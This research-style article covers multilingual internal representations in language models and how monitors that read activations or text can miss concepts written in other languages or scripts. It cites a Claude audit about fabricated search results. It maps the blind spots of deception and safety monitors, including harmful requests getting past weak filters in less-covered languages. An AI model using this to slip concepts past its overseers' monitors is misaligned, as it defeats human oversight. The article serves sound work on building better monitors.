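# Multilingual internal representations and token-literal monitors in language models

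## What a monitor reads, and where language enters

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Companies that deploy these models and researchers who audit them often run a monitor, a program that flags signs of a concept such as deception or a request for dangerous help. Some monitors examine the text that goes in and comes out. Others examine the numbers the model computes between input and output, because these can represent a concept that never appears in the written answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and silently left them out of its reply. A readout of its internal activity at that point was full of words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud", and included a Chinese character for "fake".

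A monitor that searched this readout for the English word would have flagged it, but it would have missed the same concept if only the Chinese character had appeared. Following a sentence through a model shows how this can happen.

### From a sentence to token scores

If a model has to continue the text "The painting is a", a separate program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. A tokenizer built mainly on English would probably produce four tokens here, "The", " painting", " is" and " a", the last three including their leading spaces. Each number then selects one row of the embedding table (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*). These rows, which are lists of numbers learned in training, are all the network receives. The row for " painting" doesn't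 record that the word has eight letters, or that they are Latin, except to the extent that training happened to encode such facts.

From now on the model holds a list of numbers, an activation, at every layer and token position. The running activation at a position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it:

activation after layer j = activation after layer j − 1 + what layer j adds

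Each layer's addition at a position depends on the activations there and at all earlier positions, so at " a" the model can use information from " painting". *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with between 32 and 80 layers. An activation is a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest, and its length stays the same from the first layer to the last.

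After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (32,000 in Llama-2). A token's score is the dot product of its row with the activation, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, making each token's probability proportional to e raised to its score. After "The painting is a", the tokens " fake", " copy" and " portrait" might all have high probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

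Human language is plainly visible where tokens enter the model and where token scores come out. In between, there is only a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, with no label marking it as English or Chinese.

### One word, many tokens

Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, and the most common encoding, UTF-8, uses one to four bytes per character. Many tokenizers start from these bytes and build larger units with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, turns that pair into a new unit, and repeats. Karpathy and Turgutlu work through the string aaabdaaabac, replacing "aa" with Z, "ab" with Y, and then "ZY" with X. The result, XdXac, has five units instead of eleven. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens built this way. Because the algorithm merges the most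 frequent pairs, common words tend to become single tokens if their language makes up much of the sample, and to stay split into several tokens if their language is rarer.

The algorithm also gives different tokens to strings that readers would take for the same word. In *bpe blues*, the blogger nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's tokenizer gave number 17934 for " Example" with a space before it and 16281 for "Example" without one. The tokenizer kept " farther" as a single token but split " Farther" into " F", "art" and "her".

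Newer models also have several tokens for "fake". A page on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the internal features of open models, shows " fake", "fake", " Fake", "Fake" and "_fake" as separate tokens of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The page also shows the Chinese character 假, but as "åģĩ", because it prints each of the character's three bytes as a stand-in symbol. Someone who searched for 假 in a vocabulary written this way would find nothing and might conclude that the model has no such token.

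| Written form | Bytes in UTF-8 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| fake | 66 61 6B 65 | one |
| fake, after a space | 20 66 61 6B 65 | one, with a different number |
| Fake, after a space | 20 46 61 6B 65 | one, different again |
| 假 (Chinese) | E5 81 87 | one, different again |
| фальшивый (Russian) | 18 bytes, beginning D1 84 | depends on the vocabulary, often several |

Russian words often have no token of their own. Wendler and colleagues translated a set of simple words, mostly nouns, into several languages and counted how many Llama-2 could write as one token: 45 of 104 in German, 15 of 115 in Russian, and 1 of 99 in Estonian. The English and Chinese words were all single tokens, but only because the researchers had chosen them for that. Russian adjectives also change their endings with gender, number and case, so one adjective can appear as several different token sequences.

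A program that matches the number for " fake" therefore misses the other rows of the table. Matching fragments is also difficult, because a fragment such as "f" begins thousands of words and a monitor has no known right answer to check against. Wendler and colleagues did have one, since each prompt in their experiment had a single right answer, known beforehand. To measure how strongly Llama-2 favoured a given word, they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin it. For "flower", these include "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a leading space. For Chinese and Russian they included raw bytes, since Llama-2 can write a character such as 花 ("flower") either as one token or byte by byte. Even so, they had to exclude translations that share a first piece with the English word, as French "photographier" does with "photograph".

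A single token can also belong to several languages or have several meanings. The token "an" is common in English, French and German, and 假 can mean "false" but is also the first character of a Chinese word for "holiday".

### Ways to look inside

Because an activation has the same length at every layer, a researcher can apply the model's final step early. This is the logit lens:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(h))

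Here h is the activation at some layer and position, norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output step, and U is the unembedding matrix. The formula gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and sorting these produces a ranked list that a person can read. At " a" in the example, " fake" might appear near the top of the list several layers before the model's next-word prediction settles.

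The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last one. That is roughly true late in the network and less so earlier, and a refinement called the Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. Two other limits bear directly on languages. Wendler and colleagues point out that any part of the activation at right angles to the rows of U does not affect the scores, although later layers may still use it. Both lenses also rank only single tokens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the concept of a prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads) appears as two separate entries, "prompt" and "injection", which the person reading the list has to combine. A Russian word without a token of its own can likewise appear only in pieces, if at all.

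A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. The researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, records the model's activations h on both, and fits a direction w and a threshold so that the dot product w · h exceeds the threshold only when the property is present. The researcher has to choose and label the property in advance, a drawback that the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, raises in its introduction to lens methods. A probe may also detect information that the model represents but doesn't use.

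A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without labels to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. People then have to work out what a feature stands for, either from the texts that activate it or from the tokens whose scores it raises. The Llama-3.1-8B page cited above describes a feature that raises the scores of both English "fake" tokens and 假. For another feature on Neuronpedia, from an early layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, the ten tokens with the largest increases are all in Latin script, including " fake", "FAKE" and " phony". Neuronpedia also lists a learned feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B whose top token is 欺骗 ("deceive"), followed closely by "fake" and "deception". These lists are suggestive, but they describe only how a feature affects the output. A monitor using the Llama feature would depend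 on it also becoming active when the model reads Chinese text, which its token list does not show.

Activation patching is a causal test in which a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. The Claude study used patching on the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Its lens had shown 21, 42 and 49 appearing at successive depths, and patching confirmed that those depths were the ones that mattered for the computation. Patching makes a poor monitor because it changes what the model does, but it can check whether the representation a monitor reads plays any part in the model's behaviour.

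### What each kind of monitor depends on

Anyone who builds or evaluates a monitor has to determine whether it detects a concept or only one way of writing it.

The most literal design looks for listed tokens in a lens readout. The Claude researchers used one when they counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants reached the top ten. Such a list depends on particular rows of U, so the count stays at zero if the concept surfaces as 假 or as the fragments of a Russian word. This can happen even when the user writes in English, as in the search-results audit. Conversely, a Chinese conversation could produce English tokens in the middle layers, and an English list would then work. The language of the conversation is therefore a poor guide to which tokens belong on the list.

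A probe uses a direction learned from labelled examples, so it may detect a concept even in languages that nobody thought to list. Those examples are usually in English, however, and a probe trained only on English need not separate the concept from its English expression. Applied to Thai, such a probe might miss the concept for either of two reasons. All its scores might drop by a similar amount, so that texts with the concept still score above texts without it but fall below a threshold set on English. In that case, the probe needs only a new threshold. Or the direction might be partly wrong for Thai, so that the scores no longer rank texts correctly, and the probe needs new training examples. Tokenization can also cause errors, because an English word may occupy one position where its Russian counterpart is spread over four, and a probe applied at the wrong position scores only part of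 the word. A sparse autoencoder feature used as a detector carries a similar risk, because its direction depends on the text the autoencoder was trained on, and the person who named it may have looked only at English examples.

A text filter reads prompts, answers or the model's written reasoning, but not its activations. The filter may be anything from a list of banned words to a second language model. A word list fails as soon as the writer changes script. A trained filter can do better, but only in languages it has learned well enough, and the model it monitors may be fluent in others. If the model answers fluently in Swahili and the filter handles Swahili badly, a harmful request can get through even though nobody has disguised it. Translating everything into English first narrows that gap, but the filter then depends on the translator.

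Good results in English cannot show whether a monitor of any of these designs responds to a concept or only to its English wording, because the two occur together in English text. Telling them apart requires testing the same concept in different languages. For a monitor that reads activations, it also requires some knowledge of which language the model's middle layers are closest to.

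## Finding out which language the middle layers use

Researchers use the term "latent language" for the language whose tokens score highest when a lens decodes a middle-layer activation. Measuring it requires a model with accessible activations, a lens, and prompts with known answers, but no training.

### The measurement step by step

Most studies follow or adapt the procedure that Wendler and colleagues introduced in February 2024:

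1. Choose prompts that have one right answer in a language other than English. One of theirs lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and stops where the Chinese word should begin. The right continuation is 花 ("flower").
2. For each candidate language, list every token that could begin the answer, including fragments and raw bytes.
3. Run the model, save the activation at the last position of the prompt after every layer, and apply the logit lens to each one.
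4. At each layer, add up the probabilities of the tokens on each language's list.
5. Average these sums over all prompts and plot them against depth, with one curve per language.

In symbols, the fourth step is:

P(ℓ, j) = Σ lens(hⱼ)[t], summed over all tokens t in Start(w, ℓ)

Here hⱼ is the activation after layer j, w is the answer, and Start(w, ℓ) is the list of tokens that can begin w in language ℓ. Suppose the lens gives " flower" a probability of 0.40 at some layer, "fl" 0.05 and 花 0.02. English then scores 0.45 and Chinese 0.02, and the remaining 0.53 belongs to unrelated tokens. If both scores are near zero, the lens does not reveal the answer in either language at that layer.

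The French-to-Chinese prompts are especially useful because neither the prompt nor the expected answer contains English. If English tokens score highly halfway through the network, the English must come from the model's own processing. Wendler and colleagues also had the model repeat a word within one language and fill a gap in a sentence (for example, by naming the object people use to play soccer and basketball). They used 139 Chinese words and smaller sets in German, French and Russian.

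### English in the middle of Llama-2

Llama-2 was a natural first subject, since English makes up 89.7% of its training data and Chinese only 0.13%. In the translation and gap-filling tasks, all three sizes of the model behaved alike. Neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply, and Chinese overtook it only near the end. For translation into Chinese by the largest model, which has 80 layers, Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases:

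| Layers | Entropy of the lens's probabilities | Language ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary. Its maximum here is about 15 bits, and it is close to that in the first half of the network, so the lens shows little more than noise there.

The pattern also appeared with German, French and Russian, in a model from another family (Mistral-7B), and in translation into Estonian, which made up very little of Llama-2's training data. The main exception was repeating a Chinese word, where the probabilities of Chinese and English rose together. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization is the cause, because the detour through English seemed weaker when a language had single tokens for the answers, as Chinese did.

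Wendler and colleagues stopped short of concluding that Llama-2 translates French into English, thinks in English, and translates the result into Chinese, because they also measured a second quantity, token energy. It measures how closely an activation lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how closely those rows line up with one another. If the middle layers simply held English words, token energy should already be high there. Instead it stayed at around 20% until about layer 70 and then climbed to 30%, just as Chinese replaced English in the lens's output. Most of a middle-layer activation therefore points in directions that the lens does not capture.

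They interpret the middle layers as representing concepts, together with information about the context and the target language. On this view, English words lie nearer to these concepts than Chinese words do because the model saw so much English in training, and a different mix of training data could put another language nearest. An English word list would work reasonably well on Llama-2 whether its middle layers use English or represent concepts that lie near English words, but only the second possibility gives a reason to expect the list to fail on other models.

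### Training data, type of word and model size

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of training data by comparing three models with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers each. The models were Llama-2; Swallow, which is Llama-2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese; and LLM-jp, which was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. On Japanese tasks, the middle layers of Llama-2 favoured English, those of Swallow showed both languages, and those of LLM-jp showed mostly Japanese. When LLM-jp repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences, English was almost absent from its middle layers.

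The results for languages outside the main training mix matter more for monitoring. In LLM-jp's middle layers, Japanese scored well above English when the model had to produce a Chinese word, but English scored higher when the target was French. A monitor that searched LLM-jp for English and Chinese words during a Chinese conversation could miss a concept that surfaced in Japanese. But the match between related languages was not perfect. When Swallow translated between French and Chinese, Japanese scored higher with French as the target, and Zhong and colleagues could not explain why.

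Single-word answers also leave out most of what a model writes. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four larger models generate 720 sentences each, then decoded the earlier layers to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared there. As Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English before the model wrote the French words. The grammatical words "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. Generally, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions and determiners seldom did in Llama-3.1-70B or in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages.

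In Mandarin, the share of all words with an English forerunner was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. These figures avoid a problem with the Dutch ones, where a word such as "water" is spelled the same in Dutch and English, so it is impossible to tell which language the lens is showing. The shares include grammatical words, so the rate for nouns and verbs should be higher, which would help a monitor that looks for words like "fraud" and "trick". But a monitor that relied on English alone would work much less well on Aya than on Gemma.

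Schut and colleagues suggest that more multilingual training reduces the detour through English, and that model size may matter too. Their four models differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot separate the two. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, made a cleaner comparison with three sizes each of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion). They gave the models multiple-choice questions from three collections, one of which covers 122 languages. At every fourth layer they computed:

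log [ P(answer choices in the prompt's language) / P(the same choices in English) ]

A value above zero means the prompt's language is ahead of English. In the middle layers of the two smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen, the value was below zero, as the Llama-2 results would suggest. In Gemma 2 27B, the prompt's language moved ahead from layer 22 onwards, and Lim and colleagues report a similar shift at layer 4 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and at layer 40 in the 32-billion-parameter one. If this holds generally, replacing a small model with a larger one from the same family could weaken an English-based monitor even if the monitor is unchanged.

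It may not hold generally. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen-3-32B in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and found English dominant until about layer 55. Bloom-7.1B, a much smaller model built to be multilingual, gave English a probability below 0.1 throughout. Neither result would be expected from the model's size. Lim and colleagues used a different generation of Qwen and scored given answers, whereas Tamo and colleagues decoded the top-ranked token at each layer and classified the resulting words with a language identifier. Either difference might explain the disagreement. The effect of size therefore remains uncertain, but several studies support an effect of training data.

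### Methods that disagree about the same activation

Different methods can give very different results for the same model and prompt. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, examined up to 12 models and 27 languages and applied three methods to the same activations. The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer so that the activation better predicts the model's final state. The third method doesn't use the vocabulary. It records activations at each layer for up to 100 texts per language and fits a Gaussian distribution (in effect a cloud of points) to each language. It then gives a new activation a probability for each language based on how well it fits that language's cloud.

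They first repeated the word tasks with the logit lens on three models of similar size. In Llama-2-7B, English often kept a high probability even when neither the source nor the target language was English. English was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three, where the target language's probability also rose in earlier layers. These results agree with the earlier work on training data.

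The methods disagreed on exam questions in ten non-English languages, where the model had no fixed answer to complete. Bayazit and colleagues had the model write short continuations from its middle layers and classified their language. Much of the probability went to English with the logit lens, but shifted towards the question's language with the tuned lens. The clouds also favoured the question's language, and did so earlier in the network. The gap was widest in models of moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Between half and three quarters of the way through that model, the logit lens still strongly favoured English while the clouds already favoured the question's language.

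Nobody can observe a latent language directly, so the study cannot establish which method is right. An activation may resemble other activations from Turkish text and still raise the scores of English tokens. Choosing a method is easier for a monitor than for a theory of multilingual models. Someone building a word list for a lens readout should measure with the same lens, because the list depends on which tokens that lens will show. For training a probe, the arrangement of activations from different languages matters more, and comparing the clouds of activations comes closer to measuring it.

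*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) gives evidence against the claim that language disappears from the middle layers. Its answer to the title question is "Everywhere". Martins and Dunn took 400,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and averaged the activations of Llama 3.2 1B over each sentence. In layer 8 of 16, at least 98% of the sentences in each language lay closest to the average for their own language, whereas the three versions of a sentence should lie close together if the middle layers encoded only meaning. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the activations. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and 0.88 at both the middle and last layers.

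This seems to contradict Tamo and colleagues, who measured the cosine similarity between activations for the same question in two languages. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two activations point in the same direction.) In layers 6 to 55 of Qwen-3-32B, it was near 0.99 for English and Spanish, and just under 0.9 for English and Hindi. Much of the conflict probably comes from how similarity was calculated. Activations at one layer tend to share a large component, which keeps the raw similarity high for almost any two texts. Martins and Dunn removed that component by standardising the activations first, which exposes smaller differences. High similarity also doesn't show that a model is using English, since it reached 0.97 to 0.99 in Bloom's middle layers, where the lens showed hardly any English. The 2026 study *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* found that in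 R1-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length, activations for high-resource languages were consistently more similar to English ones.

Martins and Dunn used only one small model. Their results rule out a strict division in that model between layers with and without information about language. They do not show that the model uses this information at every layer. They are also consistent with the finding that English tokens score highest in the middle layers, because the same activation can record that the input was Portuguese and lie close to an English word.

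Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to find the depth at which information about the output language affects what a model writes. They copied the activation at the last prompt position from one translation prompt into another that asked for a different language. In Gemma 3 4B, copying from a prompt that asked for English switched most outputs to English from about layer 16 of 34. The switch worked equally well when the activation came from an unrelated sentence, or was an average over many sentences, so what the activation supplied at that depth was a general signal for English. Information about the particular sentence had an effect one layer later. Switching to a language other than English usually worked only from layers 22 to 24, and succeeded less often. The same order appeared in two other models:

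| Model | Number of layers | English signal | Sentence content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer got roughly the same result with the logit lens when they added up probabilities for whole writing systems. Just before Gemma began translating from English into Russian, all Cyrillic tokens together had 5–10% of the probability up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. For translation from English into Norwegian, the probability of common English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3%. These prompts contain English, so the readings alone would be weak evidence of an English default, but the patching results also suggest one. The rise in function words also shows that Schut and colleagues' finding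 about grammatical words depends on the model and on what is measured. They looked for the English equivalent of the word that the model went on to write, whereas Qian and Scherrer counted any English function word.

### Choices that can create a false result

Two languages can appear to be active at once just because their answers begin with the same token, whose probability then counts towards both. Wendler and colleagues discarded such words, but Bayazit and colleagues did not discard words for this reason alone, so some of the overlap between languages in their curves could come from shared first tokens. Chinese and Japanese need particular care because even words that are written differently can share a first token. Zhong and colleagues chose word pairs that differ in their characters, but one of their examples, "principle", is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese. A tokenizer that splits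 these words into characters gives both the same first token.

Zhong and colleagues scored whole words. They read the probability of the first token at a given layer, appended that token to the prompt, read the probability of the next token at the same layer, and multiplied the results. This method is biased against languages whose words split into many tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a one-token word scores 0.5 and a three-token word only 0.125. Lim and colleagues adjusted for length to reduce this bias. A subtler problem is that appending the first token of a Russian word gives the model a strong hint that the rest should be Russian.

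Adding up first tokens has the opposite weakness, since short fragments can raise a language's score through words the model is not considering. For example, about four thousand Chinese characters start with the same byte as 花. A simple control is to compute the same sum for a wrong answer of similar length in the same language. If the word for "river" scores as highly as the word for "flower" in a language where both split into short pieces, the curve reflects those pieces rather than the concept.

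Recording only the top-ranked token requires no lists and works on free text, but it omits any language that doesn't rank first. If " flower" has a probability of 0.40 and 花 has 0.35, only English is recorded for that layer. In early layers, where the probabilities are almost uniform, some token still ranks first and a language identifier still assigns it a language, even though the result is meaningless. Some models also use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. In these models, an early activation may still be close to its input token, so the lens returns the input word. This could account for some of the early lead that several studies report for the prompt's language.

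The choice of lens alone can determine which language the middle layers appear to use. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to predict the model's final output. If the middle layers favour English and the output is Chinese, a well-trained tuned lens will learn to turn the English into Chinese, which hides the middle layers' preference for English. The shift that Bayazit and colleagues observed is consistent with this. The plain logit lens avoids this problem, but its results can be unreadable in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens corrects in a different way, so its readouts need to be measured separately.

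A method that works from a fixed set of languages cannot find one outside it. In Apertus-8B, when the cloud method pointed to a language other than the prompt's, it was almost always a third language rather than English. An experiment that compared only English with the prompt's language would have missed this. The number of candidate languages also affects the figures. When Bayazit and colleagues moved from 9 languages to 21, the leading language generally had a smaller share of the probability and was more often a language other than the prompt's. Scores from studies with different candidate lists are therefore not directly comparable.

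### Measuring a new model

For a model trained mostly on English, it is reasonable to expect English nouns and verbs in the middle layers, even when users write in another language. This is enough to decide where to look first, but not to set a threshold or to leave other languages off the word list. If another language makes up a large part of the training data, its words belong on the list from the start. They may appear even when neither the user nor the model is writing in that language, as Japanese did in LLM-jp.

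Layer numbers do not carry over from one model to another. In the three models that Qian and Scherrer patched, the English signal took effect between 41% and 56% of the way through the network, and the specific target language between 71% and 88%. A monitor that reads one fixed layer could therefore pick up English words in one model and words in the output language in another. Plotting the curves for every layer takes little effort and shows where each language is visible.

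A new version of a model may also need a new measurement, depending on what changed. Bayazit and colleagues found only modest differences between base models and versions tuned to follow instructions. Tamo and colleagues trained just the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B to answer in the right language. With instructions in English and questions in other languages, the share of answers in the intended language rose from 8% to over 99% on a general-knowledge test, while the middle layers hardly changed. So the language of a model's answers is a poor guide to its latent language. Continued training on a large amount of text in a new language can change the middle layers, as it did in Swallow, where it brought Japanese into layers that had previously favoured English.

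The test prompts should resemble the monitor's real inputs. Many deployed systems place English instructions before the user's text. Tamo and colleagues found that with such mixed prompts, the language of the question no longer recovered in the late layers of Qwen-3-32B. The test words should also come from the monitor's subject, since a result for "flower" may not hold for "deception", which has more synonyms and less exact translations.

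Most of these experiments measure the word that a model is about to write. A monitor often has to detect a concept that the model never writes, as in the audit where Claude silently left out fabricated search results. There is then no known answer word to look for, and the target language may have less influence on what the lens shows. A builder can test this with texts that imply the concept without naming it, such as an obviously forged invoice in Russian, Thai and Swahili. Reading the top tokens at every position, with help from speakers of several languages, will show which words the monitor would encounter.

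## Testing whether one internal concept serves several languages

When Llama-2 translated from French to Chinese, the English word "flower" scored highly in its middle layers before the Chinese word overtook it. This correlation alone doesn't show that the languages share a representation. Later layers might not use whatever raised the English score, or the model might have separate French and Chinese representations of "flower" that both lie near the English word. To show that one representation serves several languages, a researcher has to change it in one language and check that the output changes as predicted in another.

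### Moving BOOK and LEMON between prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran this test on Llama-2-7B with activation patching. In their main example, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Each prompt starts with five translated words as examples and stops where the answer should begin. Words in capitals (BOOK, LEMON) stand for concepts rather than words in any one language.

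In one experiment, the researchers replaced the target prompt's activation at the last position after a given layer with the corresponding activation from the source prompt, then let the model finish. In another, they copied the activations at the last token of the word to translate, at a given layer and all later layers. The table shows which answer became most probable, based on averages over 200 prompt pairs.

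| Layer where copying starts | Copied at the end of the prompt | Copied at the word to translate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (LEMON in Chinese) | 书 (BOOK in Chinese) |
| 12–15 | limone (LEMON in Italian) | 书 (BOOK in Chinese) |
| 17–31 | libro (BOOK in Italian) | 柠檬 (LEMON in Chinese) |

The model assembles its answer at the end of the prompt, and the middle column shows what information has reached that position by each layer. Up to layer 11, the copied activation contains nothing specific to the task, so copying it doesn't change the answer. From layer 12 it contains the instruction to answer in Italian, and from around layer 16 it also contains the concept BOOK. Qian and Scherrer found a different order in newer models, where a specific target language other than English took effect several layers after the content. They used sentences, while Dumas and colleagues used single words with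 worked examples, so each order may be right for its task.

Copying at the end of the prompt never produces BOOK in Chinese, because that position already encodes Italian by the time it encodes BOOK. Copying at the word itself does produce it, as the right-hand column shows, but not if the copying starts after layer 15, because the end of the prompt already encodes LEMON by then.

Two explanations fit these results. The model may represent the concept separately from the language, and turn it into a Chinese word near the end. Or every concept may be bound to a language, so that the model holds a German BOOK and applies a German-to-Chinese translation step to it. To decide between these, Dumas and colleagues took BOOK from several prompts at once, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages, and copied the average of the activations into the French-to-Chinese prompt.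 If concept and language are separate, each activation is roughly a sum:

activation for BOOK in language ℓ = z(BOOK) + z(ℓ)

average over k languages = z(BOOK) + [z(ℓ₁) + … + z(ℓₖ)] / k

If the languages share a concept, the concept part is the same in every term, so averaging preserves it and blends only the language part. If each language has its own version of the concept, the average mixes five different versions. No German-to-Chinese or Russian-to-Chinese step would work on that mixture, so the probability of 书 should fall.

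Performance rose when activations were averaged across languages. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, in which the common part adds up while the errors of individual languages partly cancel. Averaging over different example words within one language pair did not help, so the benefit comes from mixing languages. They found the same improvement in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Aya 23 8B and Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 7B could also write a definition of a concept from its averaged activation, and these definitions were about as close to reference definitions as those it wrote when prompted normally.

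The result rules out the hypothesis that these models translate through separate concepts for each language, but it does not show that the shared representation is neutral between languages. If a model converted every input word into an English concept by its middle layers, averaging across languages would work just as well. One of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the expected answer, which might have helped a little. The concepts were also simple, unlike most of those a monitor has to detect.

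### What averaging improves, and when sharing begins

Some of these gaps were closed in January 2026 by Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*.

The experiment used EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, and 398 nouns with human translations. The average excluded English and both languages of the target prompt, which still left 42 source language pairs for a French-to-English prompt. Scoring the whole answer avoided the problem of words that share a first token.

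As a control, Körner and colleagues patched in activations from a prompt that repeats an English word. These activations should work best if the shared representation is just the English one. They did at first when the answer was in English, but when the answer was in Chinese or Russian, the mixed average, which contained no English, worked as well or better. This is evidence against a purely English shared representation, at least in this model.

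The researchers repeated the test on 26 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Even at early checkpoints, patching in the average gave translations about as accurate as the model's ordinary ones, or more accurate, for most language pairs. The gains were largest when translating into English (half of the training data for most of the run), smaller for Chinese (3–4%), and smallest for Russian (2–3%).

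Native speakers then labelled the patched answers. Wrong answers were more often related to the right one ("drink" for "liquor", "dress" for "skirt", "arrow" for "archer") than completely wrong. A shared representation can therefore encode the general area of meaning without specifying the exact word, and a word list that contains only "fraud" would miss a readout that gave a related word instead.

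The labels also change how to interpret the gains from averaging. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and patching shifted the model's answer from "avocado" to the expected "attorney". For French "tour", the unpatched model copied the word into English, whereas the patched model wrote "tower". In such cases, averaging over languages removes a second meaning that exists in only one of them, or makes copying less likely, but doesn't make the model better at translating. The gains still support a shared concept, but their size is a poor measure of how well languages share it.

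Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) found in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* that concepts start out language-specific and merge later, which seems to conflict with early sharing. They identified the individual neurons in BLOOM-560M that best predict whether a sentence contains a given concept. Agreement between languages was weak after 1,000 training steps, but by step 400,000 two languages shared on average about a sixth of their top 500 neurons. Körner and colleagues tested whole activations in another model, and these may work across languages before individual neurons do.

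Riemenschneider and Frank also set the neurons they had identified from Spanish sentences about earthquakes to their typical values and let the model write freely. At training step 10,000, it wrote mostly in Spanish. At step 400,000, it wrote about earthquakes mostly in English, although the procedure had used no English text. The model never wrote in Swahili when they set neurons identified from Swahili. So a model can make full use of a concept identified from one language and still express it in another.

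### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose more broadly that a model maps different kinds of input, including languages, code, arithmetic and images, into one shared space in its middle layers, and that its dominant training language anchors this space. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates meaning from the different senses.

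Their test of similarity used 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. For a sentence s, its translation t and an unrelated sentence u in the same language as t, the hypothesis predicts:

similarity(s, t) > similarity(s, u)

The comparison with u is needed because, as the previous section explained, activations at one layer tend to be similar whatever the text. Translations were more similar than unrelated pairs in all four models, including BLOOM, which has no dominant training language. The difference was clearest in the middle layers. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, the lens showed Chinese in the middle layers even for English text, so the anchor depends on the training data.

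To test for a causal effect, Wu and colleagues took the difference between the activations for "Good" and "Bad" at a middle layer of Llama-3 and added it while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. The English difference shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as one computed from Spanish or Chinese words. The intervention did little damage to the text. The score for how well a Spanish continuation fitted its beginning was 0.861 without the intervention and 0.857 or 0.859 with it, depending on the direction. A similar intervention with English number words changed sums written in digits. Given "4=1+", the model wrote "3" without the intervention and "2+1" with it. At the best intervention strength, such changes succeeded in more than 90% of cases.

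This is closer to a monitor's task than word translation is, because sentiment is a property of a whole text. But Spanish and Chinese are both well represented in training data. Also, a direction that changes the output when a researcher adds it may not be the one the model uses when it reads a text without that intervention.

### Features that respond in many languages

Patching a whole activation moves everything in it at once. Sparse autoencoder features allow a narrower test, which Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, applied to grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense. They studied the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B in 23 languages:

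1. For each property and language, train a probe on labelled sentences.
2. Estimate how strongly each autoencoder feature affects the probe's score, and keep the top 32.
3. Compare the lists across languages.
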